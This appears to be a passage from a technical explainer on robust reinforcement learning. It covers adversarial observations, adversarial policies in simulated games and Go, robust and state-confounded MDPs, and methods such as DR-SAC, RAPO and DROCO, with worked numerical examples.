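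Whether memory helps the agent also depends on how long the hidden variable keeps its value. A contextual MDP is a set of MDPs that share their states and actions. A context selects one of them for the whole episode, so the agent can use early observations to plan its later actions. Ding and colleagues allow their hidden variable to change at every step. If each value is drawn independently from a known distribution, earlier values carry no information about the next one, so memory does not help.

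The designer can also add $c$ to the state of an SA-MDP and let the adversary hide it. The designer must then choose again which states the policy should do well in, as in the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues. Policies that favour action 0 do well when $c$ is 0 and badly when it is 1. If the designer weights the two starting states by their probabilities, as Han and colleagues propose, and $c=1$ has probability 0.1, the best policy is again "always action 0".

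### States that the agent reaches by mistake

Training against false observations can give some protection against shifts in the true state, because the attacks take the agent to states that it would otherwise avoid. A walking robot that stumbles under attack gets practice in recovering its balance. If someone later pushes it and it stumbles in the same way, that practice should help, even though the push changed the true state.

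This protection covers only states the agent could have reached through its own actions, as the mixture formula shows. Attacks may send a delivery robot into any corridor it could have entered by choice, but not into a room whose door stayed locked throughout training. In the four-state environment, attacks add $[0,1]$ to the agent's experience but never $[1,0]$ or $[1,1]$. If the floor turns to ice, practice at recovering from stumbles may not help much, because the same movements now have different effects.

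Methods that penalise changes in action give the agent less of this practice. SA-PPO, for example, uses false states only to calculate its penalty. The agent still acts on correct observations, so the false states do not lead it to any new states.

A state can also be unfamiliar even though its transition rules haven't changed. If traffic at night behaves as it does by day, an exact solution of an ordinary MDP would give Ding and colleagues' car the right actions on a busy night, because the Bellman equation covers every state, including those the car has never visited. The car fails because its neural network learns mainly from the states the car visits. In the four-state environment, even exact solutions fail when $c$ changes, because the transitions from a familiar state are then different.

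### When a smooth policy helps

A network trained to choose similar actions in similar states should also act sensibly in a new state close to a familiar one. If a robot's knee bends slightly further than it did in training, the motor command for the nearest familiar angle is probably still good. Li and colleagues analysed how robust policies learn and suggest that enough robustness may improve generalisation. But their attacks change only the observations, so their experiments do not show how far this holds when the transitions change.

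The benefit depends on which states the designer treats as similar. Two numbers between 0 and 1, brightness and traffic, can describe the car's situation. Training covers busy days, $(1,1)$, and quiet nights, $(0,0)$. A busy night is $(0,1)$, which is far from both. If $B(s)$ allows each number to change by at most 0.05, the penalty at the training states does not constrain how the car drives on a busy night.

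Suppose instead that $B(s)$ allows any change in brightness but none in traffic. The car then has to drive on a busy night as it does on a busy day, which is correct. If $B(s)$ also allows any change in traffic, the car has to drive the same way in every state and cannot slow down for traffic. A defence against false observations can cover this shift only if the designer already knows that brightness is irrelevant.

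More generally, suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ affects neither the reward nor the way $x$ changes. Then $y$ can lower the reward only by changing the agent's choice of action, and a given value of $y$ has the same effect on that choice whether it is false or real. So if a policy guarantees a certain reward when an adversary can report any value of $y$, it guarantees the same reward when $y$ really takes those values.

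The condition fails when both parts matter. In one of Ding and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm learns to open doors whose handles are low when the door is near and high when it is far, and the test reverses this pairing. The arm needs both the height and the distance to open the door, so neither is irrelevant. On the shifted versions of their eight tasks, ATLA, the method with a learned adversary, earned a higher reward than plain SAC on four and a lower reward on the other four.

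### An opponent that wins by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a case that is harder to classify. In the game You Shall Not Pass, one simulated humanoid robot has to run to a finish line while another tries to block it. The runner was an existing agent trained by self-play against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze its policy and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

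The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner often falls over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for the normal one.

The runner's observations were correct, because the blocker really was lying there. For the runner, the blocker's policy $\beta$ is part of the transition kernel:

$$p(s'|s,a)=\sum_b\beta(b|s)\,T(s'|s,a,b).$$

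Here $b$ is the blocker's action and $T$ describes the physics of the game. A different $\beta$ gives a different kernel, so the new blocker shifts the true state. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish SA-MDPs from two-player games, in which the opponent's actions change the true state.

Yet the harm came through what the runner saw. Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the blocker's position with a constant value taken from a typical start of the game. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the same adversary. Masking hurt the runner in ordinary play, raising the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. Gleave and colleagues point out that extra information never has negative value for an ideal Bayesian agent. The runner did better against the adversary when masked because it responded badly to what it saw.

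Let the two parts of the state, $x$ and $y$, be the runner's body and the blocker's body. As long as they do not touch, the blocker can affect the runner's body only by influencing the runner's actions. A policy robust to false observations of the blocker's position would therefore also be robust to strange real positions. But a normal blocker does make contact, so a runner that ignores its position does worse in ordinary games.

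The runner did not lose merely because its opponent was unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all, which the runner had not met in training. These opponents won less than 1% of the games in You Shall Not Pass and in a sumo game, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. The activity in the victims' networks was almost as unusual against the random opponent as against the adversary. So an agent may still cope with a state it was not prepared for, and the argument from Ding and colleagues' premises shows only that it is not guaranteed to. The lack of a guarantee is much more serious when an adversary searches for the agent's weaknesses.

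Further training helped the runner against the adversary it trained on, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against this adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly avoided this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Once its observations no longer misled the runner, the attack worked through physical contact, and an obstacle would remain in the runner's path even if the runner misread the blocker's position.

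### Attacks on Go programs

Later work applied this kind of attack to Go, in which both players see the whole board. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes how Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group because KataGo fails to defend it in time. Human amateurs can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

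The opponent changes while the rules stay the same, and the new opponent leads the game to positions that are rare when KataGo plays against itself. KataGo still sees the board correctly, so a defence against false observations would have no errors to correct.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences that address the program's training or design instead:

- KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of the program's training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary. A new one with a larger ring still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when the program used 65,536 search steps per move.
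- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training an adversary, for nine rounds. The program usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, given at least 16 search steps per move. But an adversary trained separately, with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 search steps.
- They also replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The same class of attack beat this program too, so the weakness does not come from the convolutional design.

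Almost all the reliable attacks used some form of the ring. The variations look minor to a human, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. One attack that didn't use the ring led KataGo to give away two stones, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider the program superhuman.

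Longer searches generally reduced the adversaries' win rates but did not remove the weakness. KataGo observes the board correctly and searches with the exact rules, so its model of what each move does is also correct, but it still misjudges the resulting positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that always faces an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way has little incentive to explore positions neither would choose.

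## Robust MDPs: guarding against changed transitions

In a robust MDP, the agent always sees the true state and the adversary chooses the transition kernel, whereas in an SA-MDP the adversary falsifies what the agent sees and leaves the kernel alone. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, credit the robust MDP model to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it back to 1973.

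### The uncertainty set and the worst-case backup

The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of transition kernels that the agent might face. The agent commits to a policy, the adversary picks the kernel in $\mathcal P$ that is worst for that policy, and the designer looks for

$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,p),$$

where $J(\pi,p)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $p$.

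A designer who estimates the transition probabilities from limited data can put a confidence interval around each estimate and let $\mathcal P$ contain every kernel whose probabilities lie within these intervals. If $\mathcal P$ contains the true kernel with probability 0.95, the robust policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. The intervals account only for estimation error, so if a battery ages after the data is collected, the designer has to judge separately how much the transition probabilities could change.

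Suppose the adversary may choose from a separate set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ for each state and action. The best guaranteed value then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

A backup is one evaluation of the right-hand side. For example, an action might lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. Without the reward and the discount, the ordinary backup is the average, 9. If $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains every distribution within total variation distance 0.2 of the nominal one, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and the robust backup is $0.7\cdot10+0.3\cdot0=7$.

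Subtracting a penalty from the ordinary average gives the same result. The penalty is the radius times the gap between the two values, so the calculation is $9-0.2\cdot10=7$. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this kind of shortcut for a family of ball-shaped sets, which makes a robust update about as fast as an ordinary one.

For the can-collecting robot, a radius of 0.4 around the transitions for searching on a high battery is just large enough to include the aged battery from the first section. If recharging still works reliably, the robust value of the high state is the 13.0 calculated there. Waiting for cans yields only 10, so the robot should still search. Robust planning doesn't change the policy here, but it gives the designer a worst-case value for it.

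### Why rectangularity makes the problem solvable

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the adversary can choose the transitions for each state and action separately, an assumption called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. A weaker assumption, $s$-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but may tie together the transitions of different actions in that state. Some deterministic policy is always optimal with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, but with $s$-rectangular sets the agent may have to randomise. In a two-state example by Grand-Clément, the optimal policy takes one of its two actions with probability $\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$.

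Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm is known or likely to exist. The proof turns a road network into a robust MDP whose worst-case kernel shows whether a round trip can visit every town exactly once. The problem is hard because the adversary's choice of road out of one town limits its choices in the others.

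With a rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary's problem against a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, as in an SA-MDP, except that its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities. The adversary's problem is therefore about equally easy to solve in the two models.

Robust MDPs and SA-MDPs differ in whether one policy is sure to be best from every starting state. In a robust MDP the agent sees the true state, so it can choose its action separately in each state, just as the adversary can. If the rectangular set is also closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), one memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Repeated backups converge to its value, and each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. In an SA-MDP, false observations link the agent's choices in different states, which is why no policy in the three-state example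 is best from every starting state.

### Why it also makes policies cautious

A rectangular adversary can combine changes that no single cause would produce. Grand-Clément shows this with a one-step problem in which a parameter $p$ affects two states. We can read $p$ as the chance of rain and the agent as a trader who is equally likely to start the day at a market or at home. The best action at the market earns $1-p$. At home, the trader can rest and earn 0, or sell umbrellas and earn $2p-1$.

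Rain hurts the market but helps the umbrella trade, so the trader can hedge. Tossing a coin at home between resting and selling umbrellas gives an average of

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-p)+\tfrac12(2p-1)\bigr]=\tfrac14,$$

whatever the weather. A rectangular set lets the adversary send rain to the market and sunshine to the trader's home on the same day. The hedge then earns $-\tfrac14$, and the most that the trader can guarantee is 0, by resting.

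In a real machine, a worn battery or a change in friction affects many states together. Using a rectangular set protects the agent against every combination of such effects, including impossible ones, but reduces its reward. Structured uncertainty sets, such as those built around a hidden common cause, keep the links between states.

A convex rectangular set can also remove the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, and then the agent returns to the start and chooses again. The adversary decides once, at the beginning, which action is rewarded. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best memoryless policy picks each action with equal probability every time, for an expected return of 2.37. An agent that picks at random only the first time, then uses the result to choose the rewarded action from then on, has an expected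 return of 4.29.

This set contains only two kernels. If the designer adds all their mixtures, the adversary can make both actions succeed half the time. Memory is then useless, and the guaranteed value falls to 2.37. Adding the mixtures makes the problem easier to solve, but if the designer knows that a robot's joint is either intact or broken, the robot can no longer benefit from trying to find out which.

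### The agent trusts what it sees

In the equation for a policy's worst-case value in an SA-MDP, the adversary's choice appears inside the policy, as $\pi(a|\hat s)$. In a robust MDP it comes after the policy:

$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr].$$

The agent chooses its action based on the true state $s$. The disturbance comes after the action, and the agent correctly observes the resulting state at the next step.

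Protecting against changed transitions does not protect against false observations. If the designer knows the transitions exactly, the uncertainty set contains only the nominal kernel, so the minimum has no effect and the robust policy is the ordinary optimal one. In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, this policy has a return of 100 when the agent observes the true state and 0 when an adversary chooses the observations.

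A larger uncertainty set does not necessarily protect the agent against noisy observations. Grand-Clément proves that with a closed, convex and rectangular set, any memoryless policy that is robustly optimal from every state is also an ordinary optimal policy for the worst kernel in the set. Such a policy prepares the agent for a harsher environment but still relies on correct observations.

If we make the reward in the three-state example depend only on the state and the chosen action, not on where the action leads, then moving in state 1 and staying in states 2 and 3 earns 1 per step under every possible kernel. This policy keeps its full value of 100 even if the uncertainty set contains all kernels, but an adversary that shows it the wrong states still reduces its value to 0. The opposite holds for "always action 0" in the four-state environment of the previous section, which keeps its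 value when the adversary shows it the wrong states but loses value when the transitions change.

A robust MDP can also protect against a sensor that fails only occasionally. If each reading has at most a 0.1 probability of being false, whatever has happened before, the agent takes its intended action with probability at least 0.9. The distribution of the next state then stays within total variation distance 0.1 of the nominal one. A robust policy with a radius of 0.1 for every state and action therefore keeps its guarantee with this sensor, provided that the reward depends only on the states. An SA-MDP adversary may falsify every reading. Covering that could require a radius of 1, which would let the robust MDP's adversary send the environment to any state regardless of what the agent does.

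### Randomised simulators and adversarial forces

The robust Bellman equation requires listing the states and taking a minimum over distributions for each one. Engineers who train robots in simulators often use simpler approximations.

Domain randomisation, which Tobin and colleagues introduced in 2017, draws a simulator's physical parameters, such as mass and friction, from a broad distribution before each training run. The agent learns to do well on average across the draws. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 on a normal floor and 20 on ice, while a slow gait earns 70 and 60. If one simulated floor in ten is icy, the fast gait averages 92 and the slow one 69, so the agent learns the fast gait. A robust MDP that included both floors would favour the slow gait, because its worst result is 60 and the fast gait's is 20. The outcome of domain randomisation therefore depends on how often the designer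 includes ice, not just on whether it is included.

Pinto and colleagues applied adversarial training to simulated robots in the same year. A second agent pushes on the robot's body, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two agents learn in turn, as in ATLA, but the pushes change the true state. The forces available to the adversary replace an explicit uncertainty set, so a robot that has learned to withstand pushes at its feet may not have experienced transitions like those of a heavier body.

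Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, criticise both approaches. Domain randomisation weights harmless and harmful parameters equally, which can make training inefficient or the policy needlessly cautious. Adversarial training is often unstable and may protect the agent only against disturbances close to those it encountered in training. Any method that tests a finite number of kernels can also miss a worse one between them.

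### Calculating the worst case instead of searching for it

DR-SAC, the method of Cui and colleagues, and RAPO, the method of Kim and Sreenath, avoid that last problem with a formula. Both let the next-state distribution $q$ vary within a KL divergence $\delta$ of the nominal distribution $p$. The lowest expected value in this set is

$$\min_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\delta}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')=\max_{\beta\ge0}\Bigl\{-\beta\ln\sum_{s'}p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}-\beta\delta\Bigr\}.$$

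A search over all distributions in the set becomes a search for a single number, $\beta$. In the example with values of 10 and 0, a radius of $\delta=0.154$ gives $\beta\approx7.4$ and a worst case of 7, the same worst case as a total variation distance of 0.2 gives. Any other $\beta$ gives a lower result, such as 5.6 at $\beta=3$. An error in $\beta$ can therefore only make the agent too cautious, as long as the average inside the logarithm is accurate.

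The two distances can lead to different decisions. Suppose a second action leads with certainty to a state worth 8. An ordinary agent prefers the first action, which is worth 9. With the KL set, the first action's value falls to 7 while the second keeps its value of 8, so the second is better. With the total variation set, the adversary can redirect 0.2 of the second action's probability to the state worth 0. This lowers its value to 6.4, so the first action is better again.

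The second action keeps its value because a KL set of this form can make rare transitions more common but cannot add any that have probability 0 in the nominal environment, however large $\delta$ is. In the four-state environment of Ding and colleagues, the move from $[0,0]$ to $[1,0]$ never occurs in training, so an agent that used the exact nominal kernel and a KL set would be no better prepared for it than an ordinary agent.

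DR-SAC adapts soft actor-critic to this worst case and learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The formula needs a separate $\beta$ for every state and action, so Cui and colleagues train a network to predict $\beta$. This cut training time by more than 80% compared with RFQI, an earlier robust method. Continuous data usually contain only one next state for each state and action, in which case the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the formula returns the ordinary value, with no allowance for the worst case. They therefore train a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to produce several plausible next states.

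On five continuous control tasks with common perturbations, DR-SAC earned up to 9.8 times the average reward of plain soft actor-critic. The largest ratio may reflect a very low reward for the unprotected agent as much as a high one for DR-SAC. Cui and colleagues also prove that an idealised version converges to the robustly optimal policy, but the proof assumes a finite number of actions, and continuous control tasks have infinitely many.

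RAPO builds on PPO and guards against changed dynamics at two levels. First, at each step, a network predicts $1/\beta$ for the current state, and a numerical search corrects the prediction to respect the limit on the KL divergence. Small errors in $1/\beta$ have little effect because the formula is at its maximum at the correct value and changes slowly nearby. Second, RAPO keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and draws more often from those in which the current policy does badly. A second KL limit restricts how far the sampling weights can move from their starting values.

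In the example with the two gaits, where 10% of the floors are icy, a limit of 0.154 allows the share of icy floors to rise to 30%. The fast gait is still better, by 76 to 67. A limit of 0.51 allows the share to rise to 50%, and the slow gait is better, by 65 to 60. The designer can thus adjust the limit to choose a policy between the average case and the worst case.

Kim and Sreenath argue against the simpler shortcut of sampling a few next states and using the lowest value among them. With $m$ equally likely samples, this amounts to a KL divergence of $\ln m$, or about 2.3 for ten samples, which is far above a limit such as 0.154 and makes the agent too pessimistic. They report that RAPO outperformed other robust methods and coped better with dynamics outside its training range.

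### Learning from one robot for another

The training data may come from an environment with the wrong transitions. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who has a little data from the robot that will use the policy and much more from a source with different dynamics, such as an imperfect simulator. The robot's dynamics may also change after training, for example through wear.

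The first experiments tested an existing method, IGDF, which favours source data that resemble the target robot's. Restricting the joints of the one-legged Hopper reduced IGDF's score by 40.9% at a medium level and by 72.4% at a hard one, even with the full set of target data. The policy was more fragile when target data were scarce. A mild change to the robot's body reduced the score by 21.8% with all the target data, but by 66.9% with a tenth of them.

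Their own method, DROCO, applies a robust backup to the source data only:

1. Train seven networks on the target data to predict the next state.
2. For each transition in the source data, let all seven predict where the same action would have taken the target robot.
3. Find the lowest value among the predicted states, and subtract a multiple $\beta$ of the shortfall from the value of the recorded next state (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above).
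4. For the target data, use the ordinary backup.

If the recorded next state is worth 10 and the lowest prediction is worth 6, the shortfall is 4, so the backup uses 6 at $\beta=1$ and 8 at $\beta=0.5$. Values of $\beta$ at or below 1 worked best on most tasks, which suggests that the plain minimum is often too pessimistic. DROCO also limits the influence of single large errors on the value estimates.

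The theory behind DROCO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution over next states into another. Unlike a KL set, a Wasserstein set can include transitions to next states that never occurred in training, if they are close to ones that did. Qiao and colleagues state that the worst case over all kernels within distance $\epsilon$ is the same as moving each next state to the worst state within $\epsilon$ of it.

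This equality does not hold in general. Suppose the next state is certain and worth 10, and the only worse state is a cliff edge two units away, worth 0. A kernel that leads to the cliff edge half the time moves the next state by one unit on average and has an expected value of 5. But no state within one unit is worth less than 10, so the second calculation gives 10. DROCO's guarantee therefore covers changes that move every next state by a small distance, but not changes that are small only on average.

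The experiments used a tenth of a standard data set as target data, and source data from robots with restricted joints or altered bodies. Without further changes after training, DROCO scored best on 9 of 16 tasks with restricted joints in the source. Its total score was 1,105, against 970 for the next best method, OTDF, which also selects source data by similarity to the target data.

Qiao and colleagues then changed the dynamics after training. The harshest of their adversarial tests replaced each next state with the nearby state that had the lowest estimated value. On HalfCheetah, at the largest perturbation scale, DROCO lost 37.9% of its score, OTDF 73.6% and IGDF 84.0%. The perturbation formula uses the replacement state in both the policy and the value estimate, so it describes a real state shift. An observation attack would give the replacement only to the policy and calculate the value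 at the original state.

The next table converts these percentage losses into scores, using each method's score without perturbation.

| HalfCheetah | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Altered body, mild | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Lowest-value next states, largest scale | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

OTDF is the best choice if the dynamics stay the same, but DROCO is better under both perturbations. DROCO's advantage in the lowest-value test is expected, because that test closely resembles the worst case in its training. The altered body is a more independent test, because the source data for this policy came from a robot with a restricted joint and a normal body. DROCO lost 42.1% with the altered body, compared with 19.3% under a mild joint restriction. Neither OTDF nor IGDF aims to protect against changes after training, so the comparison does not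 show how DROCO would perform against DR-SAC or RAPO.

Qiao and colleagues also added random errors to the states in 30% of the source data the agent learned from, but not to what it observed when it acted. Averaged over eight data sets, DROCO's score fell from 74.4 to 41.7. DROCO still scored higher than the other methods, which ranged from 28.9 to 35.6, and rescaling the observations raised its score to 48.7.

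## Shifts driven by a hidden common cause: robust state-confounded MDPs

The robust state-confounded MDP (RSC-MDP) of Ding and colleagues restricts the uncertainty set to changes that one hidden variable can cause. The adversary chooses the distribution of that variable, which determines the transitions.

### How a policy comes to rely on a coincidence

A confounder is an unobserved variable that influences two or more others. For the self-driving car, the sun and human activity make brightness and traffic rise and fall together in training, although neither causes the other. Such a correlation is spurious, because it disappears when the confounder behaves differently.

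Suppose brightness $x$ and traffic $y$ are each 0 or 1 and always equal in training. The right speed is 60 km/h on an empty road and 30 km/h on a busy one. A policy that drives at $60-30\,[wx+(1-w)y]$ is correct in training for every $w$. If the weights on both inputs start at zero, gradient descent updates them identically and ends at $w=0.5$. On a busy night, with $x=0$ and $y=1$, this policy drives at 45 km/h instead of 30.

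More training in the same environment doesn't help, because brightness and traffic always change together there. Experimenting doesn't help either, because the car cannot control the brightness or the traffic. Most work on confounding in reinforcement learning addresses a different problem, which arises in recorded data. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how, if doctors reserve an aggressive treatment for the sickest patients, their records can show worse outcomes with the treatment even when it helps. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies data of this kind, in which a hidden variable affects the action, the reward and the next state. An agent that chooses its own actions removes the link between the hidden variable and the action, but the link between brightness and traffic remains.

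Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of spurious correlation. In a distraction correlation, one variable is irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot arm must lift a cube that is green whenever it is on the left of the table and red whenever it is on the right. In a composition correlation, both variables matter. For example, a robot that stacks a cube on a plate needs both positions, but in training the cube and the plate are always on the same side.

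*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* argues that a policy which relies only on causal predictors is inherently robust to shifts. This suits the coloured cube task, where the robot can ignore the colour. But the stacking robot has no irrelevant input to ignore, so it still lacks practice with a cube on one side and a plate on the other.

### Putting the confounder into the model

A state-confounded MDP (SC-MDP) adds a set $C$ of confounder values to an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps $T$. At each step $t$ the environment draws a value $c_t$ from a distribution $P^c_t$. It then draws each coordinate $i$ of the next state from its own distribution, $\mathcal P^i_t(\cdot|s_t,a_t,c_t)$. The agent sees $s_t$ but not $c_t$, and the reward depends only on the state and the action. Averaging over the confounder gives the transition kernel that the agent experiences:

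$$p_t(s'|s,a)=\sum_{c}P^c_t(c)\,\mathcal P_t(s'|s,a,c).$$

In the RSC-MDP, the uncertainty set contains every confounder distribution within a radius $\sigma$ of the one in training. The functions $\mathcal P_t$ stay fixed. If an adversary may choose the confounder distribution separately in each state, the best guaranteed value satisfies

$$V_t(s)=\max_{\pi_t}\min_{P}\sum_a\pi_t(a|s)\Bigl[r_t(s,a)+\sum_cP(c)\sum_{s'}\mathcal P_t(s'|s,a,c)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Bigr],$$

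where $P$ ranges over the uncertainty set. The minimum stands outside the sum over actions, so the adversary has to choose one distribution for all of them. This gives the agent a reason to randomise.

Ding and colleagues prove that every RSC-MDP has a policy that is best from every state and at every step. However, their definition allows only one confounder distribution per time step, while their proof lets the adversary choose a new one for each next state. Grand-Clément's umbrella trader example shows why this matters. Suppose a first step sends the trader to the market or home with equal probability, and the weather is the same in both places. From that first step, the best plan is to toss a coin at home between resting and selling umbrellas, but a trader who is already at home does best to rest. No single policy does both, so the theorem requires an adversary that can choose separately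 in each state. With a fixed starting state and finitely many states and actions, a best policy exists whether or not the adversary can do this.

### Why a ball of kernels covers the shift poorly

A robust MDP usually allows every kernel within some distance of the nominal one. Suppose the car's next conditions are a busy day or a quiet night, each with probability 0.5. If special events make every night busy, the total variation distance from the nominal distribution is 0.5. A ball with that radius includes this shift, but also kernels under which the car crashes half the time whatever it does. A radius of 0.1 covers events on at most one night in five and still lets the adversary cause a crash in a tenth of all steps.

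A change of $\sigma$ in the confounder's distribution changes each next-state distribution by at most $\sigma$. A robust MDP with a ball of radius $\sigma$ therefore always covers the shift, so its guarantee is valid, but it may be far too low. In the four-state environment of Ding and colleagues, with 11 steps and a radius of 0.1, the policy "always action 0" still has a value of at least 10 under a confounder shift. The robust MDP guarantees only 6.9 because its adversary can also push the environment out of a good state at every later step, which never happens in the real environment.

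Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point geometrically. They treat the nominal kernel as a weighted average of known kernels and put the ball around the weights. With three states and two equally weighted kernels, a ball of radius 1/8 around the weights gives a line segment of possible next-state distributions. The smallest total variation ball that covers this segment has a radius of 0.1 and fills a two-dimensional region around it.

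An SC-MDP with finitely many confounder values is such a weighted average, with the confounder's probabilities as the weights. But Liu and Xu let the adversary choose different weights for each state and action, so the agent gains nothing from randomising.

### The four-state example at different radii

Ding and colleagues use the four-state environment to prove that solving an RSC-MDP can protect an agent where solving a robust MDP does not. If the confounder $c$ is 1 with probability $\rho$, an agent in this environment that chooses action 0 with probability $q$ earns $1+10\,[q(1-\rho)+(1-q)\rho]$ on average.

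In training, $\rho=0$, so a confounder radius of $\sigma$ lets the adversary choose any $\rho$ from 0 to $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 0.5, the agent does best to choose each action with probability 0.5, which earns 6 for every $\rho$. If it chose action 0 more often, the adversary would raise $\rho$ to $\sigma$, and if it chose action 1 more often, the adversary would keep $\rho$ at 0.

The optimal policy for the robust MDP with a total variation ball instead takes action 0. The adversary in this model can send the environment to a worthless state after either action, and never has to pick a kernel that makes action 1 succeed. The next table gives the worst-case value of each policy when the confounder shifts.

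| Confounder radius | Robust MDP policy (action 0) | RSC-MDP policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 8.5 (action 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 (either policy) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6 (equal mixture) | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 6 (equal mixture) | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 (equal mixture) | 5 |

The equal mixture earns 6 in the nominal environment, where action 0 earns 11. That loss is worth accepting only if a large shift is a real possibility.

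According to the theorem, the gap is at least $T/8$, or 1.375 for the 11 steps here, for every confounder radius $\sigma$ above 0.5. But the gap in this example is $(T-1)(\sigma-\tfrac12)$, which is only 1 at a radius of 0.6. The error is at the end of the proof, where Ding and colleagues evaluate action 0 at $\rho=0.75$ and state that this value is in the uncertainty set for any radius above 0.5, when it is in the set only for radii of at least 0.75. The gap still reaches $T/8$ from a radius of about 0.64 with 11 steps, but only from 0.75 with two steps.

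The bound holds with a different nominal environment. If $c=1$ already has probability 0.25 in training, a radius of 0.5 lets the adversary raise $\rho$ to 0.75. Action 0 is then worth at most 3.5, while the mixture still earns 6. The theorem is only a claim that suitable environments exist, so this one can replace the original.

The theorem also covers every transition radius of the robust MDP from 0 to 1, but at a radius of 1 the adversary can make both actions worthless. Action 0 and the equal mixture are then both optimal for the robust MDP, so the gap depends on which optimal policy the designer chooses. In the repaired example, this tie begins at a radius of 0.75.

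Another line of the proof takes a separate worst case for each action, and the next line returns to a shared one, but the two are not equal. With separate worst cases and a confounder radius of 0.75, action 0 is worth 3.5, action 1 is worth 1 and the equal mixture is worth 2.25. The mixture is better under a shared worst case only because a single value of $c$ cannot harm both actions at once. The definition of the RSC-MDP uses the shared worst case, so the figures in the table still hold.

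### A robust MDP with the right uncertainty set

One could object that the theorem compares two uncertainty sets rather than two kinds of model, since a robust MDP's uncertainty set need not be a ball. Suppose the set contains only the kernels for $c=0$ and $c=1$, and the adversary chooses one of them in each state before the agent draws its action. An agent that chooses action 0 with probability $q$ is then guaranteed a value of $1+10\min(q,1-q)$. The best choice is $q=0.5$, which gives a value of 6, the same as in the RSC-MDP.

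This robust MDP must use one worst case per state. If the adversary could pick a different kernel for each action, every policy would have a value of 1.

The reply is a valid objection to the theorem, but it requires the designer to know the second kernel. The designer of an RSC-MDP needs the same knowledge, because they have to specify what happens when $c=1$. In the four-state environment, $c$ is always 0 during training, so the training data can't show this. The RSC-MDP's practical advantage is that a designer may find it easier to name a common cause and its effects than to list kernels for a large environment.

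### RSC-SAC: swapping parts of the state

For a real task, Ding and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the confounder or its effects. Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates them by recombining states from training. It adds these steps to soft actor-critic:

1. The agent acts in the nominal environment and stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions and selects a fixed share of them for modification.
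3. In each selected state, it picks one coordinate at random and replaces its value with the value from another sample.
4. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward for the modified state and the original action.
5. Soft actor-critic trains on the mixture of recorded and generated transitions.

For step 3, the algorithm looks for a sample $k$ that differs strongly from the current state in coordinate $i$ but little in the others:

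$$k=\arg\max_k\frac{(s^i_t-s^i_k)^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}(s^j_t-s^j_k)^2}.$$

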